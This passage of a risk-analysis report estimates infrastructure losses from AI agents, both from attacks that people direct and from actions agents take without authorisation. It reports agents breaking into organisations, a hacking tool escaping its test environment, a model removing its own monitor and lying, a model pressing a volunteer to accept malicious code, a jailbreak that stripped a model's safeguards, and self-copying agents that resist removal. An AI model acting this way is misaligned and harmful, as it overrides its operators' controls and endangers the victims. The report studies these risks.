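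For ordinary ransomware claims, where insurers see many losses every year, falling prices are reasonable evidence that the near-term risk to insurers is manageable. Insurers have more claims data than outside researchers, and they lose money when they are wrong. A price is also harder to exaggerate than a warning from a company that sells security products.

Insurers have far less data on catastrophes. Mican explains in *What recent cyber incidents really taught us about cyber catastrophe risk* that most cyber events produce claims small enough for insurers to pay out of earnings, without using their cyber bonds. Modellers therefore test their work on smaller events, such as a cloud outage at Amazon in October 2025, and ask what would have happened if these had spread further. Such tests are useful but can't confirm the probability of an event that costs 100 times as much. Investors would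 learn little even from a few years in which no cyber bond paid out.

Prices can also fall for reasons unrelated to risk. Artemis attributes part of the drop in spreads to the amount of capital available to invest. Most insurance policies last a year, so an insurer that expects agents to become more dangerous in 2028 can keep its price low now and raise it, or add an exclusion, at a later renewal. Bond investors are committed for longer, but the bond prices discussed here all date from before July 2026. The bonds' resale prices after the Hugging Face attack would be a better guide to how investors view AI agents.

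Policy exclusions are the strongest reason not to treat low insurance prices as evidence of low risk to infrastructure. Insurers have offered cheaper policies partly because they don't cover the largest events. Some also exclude cases in which one AI failure affects many customers at once. An executive at the broker Aon, cited in Infosecurity Magazine, said the industry could absorb a single loss of $400 million, but not 10,000 related claims from one AI provider's error.

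Artzt and deVadoss compare this with nuclear power in the 1950s, when no insurer would accept unlimited liability for an accident. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. A nuclear operator's premium would have been a poor guide to the cost of a meltdown because it paid for coverage only up to a limit. A power company's cyber premium has the same weakness when the policy excludes war or grid failure.

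## Which parts of the cyber loss record carry over to AI agents

Attack counts, loss databases and insurance models mostly describe what human attackers have done. To use them for AI agents, an analyst has to decide which figures still apply, which need correcting and which to discard. The answer often differs between directed attacks and unauthorised actions, because only a directed attack involves a person who wants something from the victim.

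### The cost of an outage

Of everything in the cyber loss record, damage per outage carries over best to AI agents. A substation outage costs the same whatever caused it, so data from storm blackouts can also help estimate the cost of an attack on the grid. This comparison is most reliable for one hour of outage at one site. The total loss also depends on how long the outage lasts and how many sites lose service, and agents could change both.

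Many recorded attacks on water systems did little harm. Hammer's *The Password Was Still the Factory Default* describes a November 2023 attack on a pumping station near Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, where staff took the hacked controller offline and ran the station by hand. In Muleshoe, Texas, two months later, intruders made a water tank overflow for 30 to 45 minutes. An attacker who wants a longer outage could have an agent wipe computers, but skilled people already do that. The lengths of past outages are therefore a reasonable start for directed attacks, as long as the analyst uses destructive attacks, not pranks.

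For unauthorised actions, the correction could be upward or downward. Nobody wants the outage to continue, and the developer can stop the agent and give the operator a log of its commands. But the developer first has to notice what the agent did, which took OpenAI 54 days in the Medicare case. Until then, the operator has equipment that an unknown intruder changed for no apparent reason, and may keep it switched off while engineers check it.

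Outages could also last longer for reasons unrelated to the attacker. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, warns that organisations that replace staff with AI may lose their manual controls, or the people who know how to use them. If a plant that once switched to manual operation in an hour now takes a day to recover, the loss is 24 times as large at the same cost per hour.

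The chance that an intrusion causes an outage carries over to AI agents much less well than the cost of the outage. A ransomware gang encrypts files to get paid, whereas an agent looking for health statistics has no reason to disrupt services. An analyst can use the gangs' record to estimate that chance when someone directs an agent to carry out a ransomware attack, but not when an agent takes unauthorised actions.

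### A hundred sites with one weakness

Suppose that each of 100 water plants has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, an average of one plant fails each year. Now suppose instead that all 100 plants use the same software, which has a 1% chance each year of a fault that stops them all. The average is still one plant failure a year (100 × 1%).

| | 100 independent risks of 1% | One shared 1% cause |
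|---|---|---|
| Average failures a year | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of a year with no failure | 37% | 99% |
| Chance of ten or more failures | About 1 in 13 million | 1% |

Real risks lie somewhere between fully independent and fully shared. If only a tenth of each plant's risk came from the shared fault, the chance of ten or more failures in a year would be about 0.1%. That is still more than 10,000 times the chance if the plants failed independently, so the shared fault would account for almost all of the risk of such a bad year.

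Accumulation can also raise the average loss. Suppose each of 100 plants has a 1% chance of failing in a given year, and a single failure costs $5 million. If the plants fail independently, together they lose an average of $5 million a year. If a shared fault makes them all fail at once, they need the same few engineers, so repairs take three times as long and each failure costs $15 million. The average loss is then $15 million a year (1% × 100 × $15 million). An estimate that used the cost of isolated outages would be too low. But one software update might fix the shared fault at all 100 plants.

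Human attacks already come in clusters. Hammer cites an official count of at least 75 hacked controllers of the same make as the one at Aliquippa, including at least 34 at water and wastewater systems. Lohn points out that an attacker who only wants havoc in a region could use AI to try attacking the police station, the dam and the electric grid at once. For directed attacks, the clustering in the human record can therefore serve as a minimum for AI agents.

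The record of cyber losses caused by people provides little evidence about how unauthorised actions by AI agents cluster, because the shared causes, such as a common model or test set-up, are new. Grouping these incidents by cause would be better than using a correlation estimated from ransomware incidents.

### Attackers, motives and targets

The number of human attackers is a usable starting point for estimating directed attacks, but it needs a correction for newcomers. That correction is hard to measure because other factors also change the number of attacks. TechRadar attributes a significant increase in attacks on infrastructure to the US war with Iran, so attributing all of the growth in 2026 to AI would overstate AI's effect.

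Multiplying a past figure by the uplift from AI also fails when that figure is zero. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of amateurs attacking the control systems of a uranium processing plant. If no amateur has tried this, the result is zero whatever the uplift, so the analyst has to estimate the new figure directly.

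For unauthorised actions by AI agents, exposure replaces the number of attackers, and the risk varies with the kind of work. In ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, Zack Korman, who runs an AI security company, thinks that an agent is unlikely to commit a crime in the background while someone is chatting with it, but that the risk rises dramatically when people give it a long, difficult task and walk away.

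The motives of human attackers should carry over to directed attacks, since people still choose the goal, but they may choose a wider range of targets. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that agents make it worthwhile to attack niche systems that criminals used to ignore because each one took too much manual work. Dragos analyst Jay Deen said in Infosecurity Magazine that the intruder at the Monterrey water utility had no earlier interest in industrial equipment, and that the AI tools made that equipment more visible. Surnow expects small companies to suffer most in the United States because they can't afford the best defences.

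In Axios' *The Big One*, Kevin Mandia, who founded the security company Mandiant, predicts that a major attack will hit a few specific targets or one industry, since it makes no sense to use the best offensive tools on everything. His argument is good for attacks that use secret software flaws, which defenders can fix once they see them in use. It is weaker for attacks that use factory-default passwords, because attackers can try these at another thousand sites with little extra effort.

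The targets of past cyberattacks are no guide to which targets AI agents will attack without authorisation. Ransomware gangs look for victims who can pay, but agents' targets have depended on their tasks and have included two government bodies that would not interest an extortionist. Boston 25 News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* reports a failed attempt to hack the website of the US Education Department's civil rights office. The research lab Transluce found that the agents behind it appeared to come from OpenAI. Agents also tried and failed to get into Library and Archives Canada, though Transluce could not confidently link that attempt to OpenAI.

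### Skill and defences

A lack of skill has kept many would-be saboteurs from doing damage, so estimates for directed attacks probably need their largest correction for skill. The security company Frenos tested how well ten AI models could plan attacks on water and power systems. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that the top three commercial models produced workable plans in 89.5% to 92.9% of attempts, compared with 36.2% for the best foreign open-weight model and 5.2% for the best American open-weight model.

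These figures don't show how often real attacks would succeed. Frenos supplied the models with information about the targets, and some plans left out critical steps or assumed access that the attacker didn't have. The company also sells security services to the operators it is warning. The gap between commercial and open models is more informative, because attackers can remove safeguards more easily from open models. In the attack on a European telecoms provider, someone disabled a DeepSeek model's safeguards with a 78,000-character prompt. According to Știrile ProTV, the model then refused no requests in more than 70 sessions.

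Data on the skill of human attackers do not carry over at all to actions that AI agents take without authorisation. Every copy of a capable model has the same skill, whatever its user knows about hacking, so the limit on losses is how often a copy has a reason and an opportunity to use that skill.

The correction to attackers' success rates should depend on how well a site is defended, because a single multiplier would be too high for weakly defended sites and too low for better-defended ones. Hammer reports that more than 70% of the US water systems inspected between September 2023 and May 2024 were violating basic federal security requirements. At a site that still uses a factory password, a human attacker already succeeds almost every time, so an agent mainly adds attempts. At a better-defended company, it could also raise the success rate.

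Defenders can also use AI agents. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) cites 23 contests between AI agents in which the defending agents patched 54.3% of the vulnerabilities, while the attackers gained initial access in 28.3% of cases. When the defenders also had to keep their services running and prevent every intrusion, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The paper calls this an equilibrium, but 23 contests are too few to establish that the two sides are equal. The result applies only to organisations that use such defenders. John Watters, who runs the security company iCounter, told SC Media that a 900-employee water utility may have one person looking after everything from email to the treatment plant's controllers.

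The record of weak points exploited by human intruders also applies to unauthorised actions by AI agents, because agents get in through the same weak points. Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026) describes a break-in at WorkOS, an American technology company, by an AI hacking tool called ARTEX. A security researcher who was testing the tool said it had left its test environment by accident. ARTEX found an old internal application that was open to the internet and accepted an easily guessed login meant for developers, which any human intruder could also have used.

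### Speed and deterrence

Past attacks often failed because someone noticed them in time. Suppose defenders take ten days on average to detect an intruder, and are equally likely to do so on any day. The chance that an attacker finishes first is

P(finish) = e^(−attack time / average detection time)

In a hypothetical example, an attack that takes 30 days succeeds 5% of the time, and one that takes a single day succeeds 90% of the time against the same defences. This is why a success rate from slow human campaigns can be far too low for faster AI agents. Speeding up the one-day attack would add little, because its success rate is already 90% and can't exceed 100%.

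The correction applies to both routes. WorkOS discovered the unauthorised access on 30 October, when an employee noticed unusually heavy use of the system, and traced its start to 25 October. The tool had finished downloading the data before the discovery. Leo Simonovich of Siemens Energy writes in POWER that AI can find and exploit a flaw within 15 minutes.

Not every step gets faster, though. Lohn notes that a campaign stays slow if any necessary step stays slow, and learning how a particular plant works might be such a step. Defenders can also add delays, for example by requiring a person to approve any command that deletes many files. More attempts by an attacker give defenders more chances to find the source and shut it down.

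Deterrence still works on people who direct agents. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency (NSA), tells Axios that states know the United States would respond to an attack, and not only in cyberspace. Criminals can still go to prison. The correction to the loss record depends on whether AI makes attackers harder to identify, and Lohn thinks AI could help either attackers or investigators. An intrusion with fewer human operators leaves fewer clues to their identity, but AI can also help investigators combine the remaining evidence.

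An agent acting without instructions faces no threat of prison or retaliation. In AISI's test on the open internet, Claude Mythos 5 pressed a volunteer to accept malicious code. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the model very hard to turn away from the attack, even after telling it that real people were involved. Anthropic says its newer models are less likely to behave this way, so training may partly take the place of deterrence. Penalties could still influence the companies that build and run agents, but Surnow considers it unsettled whether a developer is liable for what its models do.

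The table gives a verdict for each factor.

| Factor | Directed attacks | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | Transfers with a correction for newcomers | Fails; use hours of agent work instead |
| Motive and choice of target | Motive transfers; targets need a correction towards smaller sites | Fails; targets depend on the task |
| Skill needed | Needs a large correction | Fails; every copy of a model has the same skill |
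| Success against defences | Needs a correction, mostly at better-defended sites | Transfers with a correction; the weak points are the same |
| Damage once inside | Cost per hour transfers; duration needs a correction | Cost per hour transfers; the chance of an outage does not |
| Speed against detection | Needs a correction for faster attacks | Needs the same correction, plus the developer's delay in noticing |
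| Deterrence | Mostly transfers | Fails for the agent; may work on its developer or user |
| Independence between events | Transfers with a correction for more sites per attacker | Fails; group events by model and test set-up |

### Outages that nobody intended

A data set can also mislead by what it leaves out. Ginter and colleagues, for example, count only deliberate attacks. Suppose an agent breaks into a water company to look for pump data and overloads a server that the plant needs. The break-in was deliberate in that the agent chose it, but no person wanted it, and neither the agent nor anyone else wanted the outage. A strict reading of their rule would exclude this case.

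An outage's classification could change over time. The break-in at Hugging Face looked like the work of an unknown attacker until OpenAI recognised its own agents. If a similar intrusion stopped a plant, analysts might count the outage as an attack, then remove it once investigators found the cause. The only such cases left in the count would be those in which no developer had come forward.

US agencies now have a category for the events missing from the cyber loss record. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied*, guidance of 16 October 2026 from NIST, the NSA and CISA defines a control incident as an agent's "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's controls. The definition includes actions that nobody intended, but it doesn't require any loss, so an agent that switches off its own monitoring meets it even if nothing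 else happens. To count outages from unauthorised actions, a database would need to record separately whether a person wanted the intrusion and whether a service stopped.

The same software can cause both intentional and unintentional incidents. *AND Magazine*, an opinion newsletter, relays press reports of an FBI alert on 13 November that criminals were using ARTEX, the tool from the WorkOS case, to automate break-ins. A victim that finds traces of ARTEX cannot tell from them alone whether anyone meant to attack.

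### Continuity or a break with the past

If ransomware economics and adapting defenders still determine losses, an analyst can multiply the losses recorded from human attackers by an uplift factor for AI. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, takes roughly this view in the Axios article. She thinks AI scales up existing weaknesses, such as insecure software, and does not create an entirely new kind of risk. Murray and colleagues built risk models of AI-assisted cyberattacks, in which most of the estimates came from AI models playing the part of experts. The number of attempts per attacker was not the main source of uplift in any of the risk models, and the rationale given was that more attempts attract more police attention and need more infrastructure.

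Lohn makes the most thorough case against assuming that attackers will gain the advantage. He collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, then asked how AI would change each. Defenders can run large models on their own hardware, while an attacker inside the network risks detection if it uses a lot of computing power or sends data out. If expert-level AI became widely available, a small utility could set up its defences as well as a large company does now. It might even become a harder target than the large company, because it has fewer systems to attack.

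But Lohn also lists ways AI helps attackers, and he concludes that no single answer covers the whole field. He calls his assessments preliminary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise warns that the balance can shift unpredictably, since a tool that finds software flaws helps both attackers and defenders. Murray and colleagues left defensive improvements out of their models because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster. It is therefore reasonable to assume that losses will arise in the same ways as before, but they may not stay near their past level.

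The opposing view is that some AI attacks would have no precedent in the record. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, consider an agent that a state builds to plan and carry out attacks without supervision. They expect states to aim such agents at electricity, fuel and water, because threatening to disrupt them puts pressure on an enemy. A smaller state might want an agent that would retaliate automatically if an enemy destroyed its government.

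An AI agent could be dangerous because it can copy itself. An agent that had spread to many networks could split its model across machines in different countries and keep spare copies of each part, so that if defenders removed some of the machines, the rest could replace them. Defenders would have to find every fragment, and they could never be sure that they had. The agent also wouldn't run out of fuel, as a rogue drone eventually does.

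Dubber and Lazar answer two technical objections. The first is that autonomous agents are too fragile. They reply that computer networks follow well-specified rules and are easier to interpret than a battlefield. WannaCry and NotPetya, two programs that could not adapt, caused more than $14 billion in damage in 2017. The second objection is that a large model would be noticed as it spread. They reply that thieves have moved hundreds of gigabytes out of company networks without being detected in time.

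The second reply is weaker. Those thefts are evidence that a model could be copied undetected, but the model would also have to run for months on other people's hardware, using scarce chips and a lot of power. Dubber and Lazar concede that a model split across slow connections would perform poorly, though they regard this as an engineering problem. They also knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed such an agent. Their argument shows that an estimate should include this scenario, but they give no probability for it.

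Nakasone suggests that a state that has already broken into systems critical to food or water could accidentally cause an outage if it lost control of an agent there. This falls between the two routes, because a person directed the break-in but nobody ordered the outage. Hammer cites a US government finding that Chinese state hackers had been inside some infrastructure networks for at least five years. They caused no known outage, presumably because they chose not to. If agents take over such operations, that restraint may no longer be a reliable guide to the risk of an outage.

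Combining the two positions in an estimate is easier than choosing between them. The record of human-caused losses, multiplied by an uplift, can represent ordinary outages, and a separate term can represent a rare event that hits many sites. Raising the uplift to include the rare event would spread a possible catastrophe over many small outages, and the exceedance curve would then understate the probability of very large losses.

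### An estimate for directed attacks

The estimate below is for the extra worldwide loss per year that agents cause by helping people attack energy, water, mining and transport. It leaves out hospitals, as the underlying count does. The calculation is

extra loss = known outages × multiplier for unreported outages × extra outages per existing one × mean cost

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Where it comes from |
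|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known outages a year from human attacks | 21 | 21 | 21 | Published count for these sectors in 2025 |
| Multiplier for unreported outages | 1 | 2 | 5 | Low assumes a complete count; middle is invented; high is scaled up from a survey |
| Extra outages per existing one | 0.1 | 0.5 | 3 | All invented |
| Mean cost per outage | $5 million | $14 million | $44 million | Low is invented; middle is the mean recorded cyber loss; high spreads the Jaguar Land Rover loss over all 57 attacks of 2025 |
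| **Extra loss per year** | **$10.5 million** | **$294 million** | **$13.9 billion** | |

In the middle column, the number of outages rises from 42 to 63, and the 21 extra ones cost $14 million each. The high column is less plausible than any of its inputs alone, because unreported outages are probably small, so a high multiplier should go with a low mean cost. In the low column, agents still add some loss, but the extra loss could be negative if defenders gain more from AI than attackers do.

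### An estimate for unauthorised actions

Records of human attackers cannot supply the frequency of agent incidents, so the estimate starts with the number of organisations that agents affect. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by 26 September 2026. Some of these had not been broken into, because the agents had only edited public web pages or impaired a service. On the same day, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. The high column treats 30,000 incidents as 30,000 separate organisations, which almost certainly overstates the number affected. The estimate also assumes that each figure is a yearly total.

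| Input | Low | Middle | High | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations affected per year | 100 | 1,000 | 30,000 | Low is OpenAI's notifications; middle is invented; high is an invented reading of "tens of thousands" |
| Share that run critical infrastructure | 1% | 5% | 10% | All invented |
| Share of those cases that stop a service | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | All invented |
| Mean cost per outage | $5 million | $14 million | $44 million | As for directed attacks |
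| Outages per year | 0.0001 | 0.05 | 30 | Product of the first three rows |
| **Loss per year** | **$500** | **$700,000** | **$1.3 billion** | |

The middle column implies one outage every 20 years. The high column implies 30 a year, which is hard to reconcile with the absence of any published case. If every such outage would have become public, a year without one gives a 95% upper limit of about three a year, by the rule of three. That limit would reduce the high estimate to about $130 million. A rate of 30 a year could be right only if operators had attributed nearly all of these outages to other causes.

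### Which input matters most

The next table changes one input at a time from its low to its high value and keeps the others at their middle values.

| Route | Input changed | Loss per year | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directed | Extra outages per existing one | $59 million to $1.8 billion | 30 |
| Directed | Mean cost per outage | $105 million to $924 million | 9 |
| Directed | Multiplier for unreported outages | $147 million to $735 million | 5 |
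| Unauthorised | Organisations affected | $70,000 to $21 million | 300 |
| Unauthorised | Share of cases that stop a service | $70,000 to $7 million | 100 |
| Unauthorised | Share that run infrastructure | $140,000 to $1.4 million | 10 |
| Unauthorised | Mean cost per outage | $250,000 to $2.2 million | 9 |

For directed attacks, the uplift affects the estimate of extra loss from AI more than any other input does. A regulator deciding whether to restrict a model needs this estimate. An insurer setting next year's premium needs the total loss from attacks, including those that would have happened without AI. The same range of uplift would change that total by a factor of less than four, and the mean cost would matter more.

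For unauthorised actions, the estimate depends most on the number of affected organisations. This is also the easiest input to improve, because developers' logs contain much of the needed information. The share of cases that stop a service is harder to estimate. There are no known outages, so even a complete list of break-ins would give only an upper limit on that share.

Neither estimate yet includes disasters in which many systems fail from the same cause. If the mildest Lloyd's grid attack has a 0.5% chance of happening each year and agents raise that to 0.75%, the expected loss rises by about $600 million a year, twice the middle estimate for all ordinary directed attacks. For unauthorised actions, if an agent has a one-in-10,000 chance each year, also an invented figure, of altering a widely used product and causing $10 billion in damage, about as much as NotPetya, that adds $1 million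 a year. All the single outages add $700,000. At one in 1,000, the addition would be $10 million, and no existing data could distinguish between those two probabilities.
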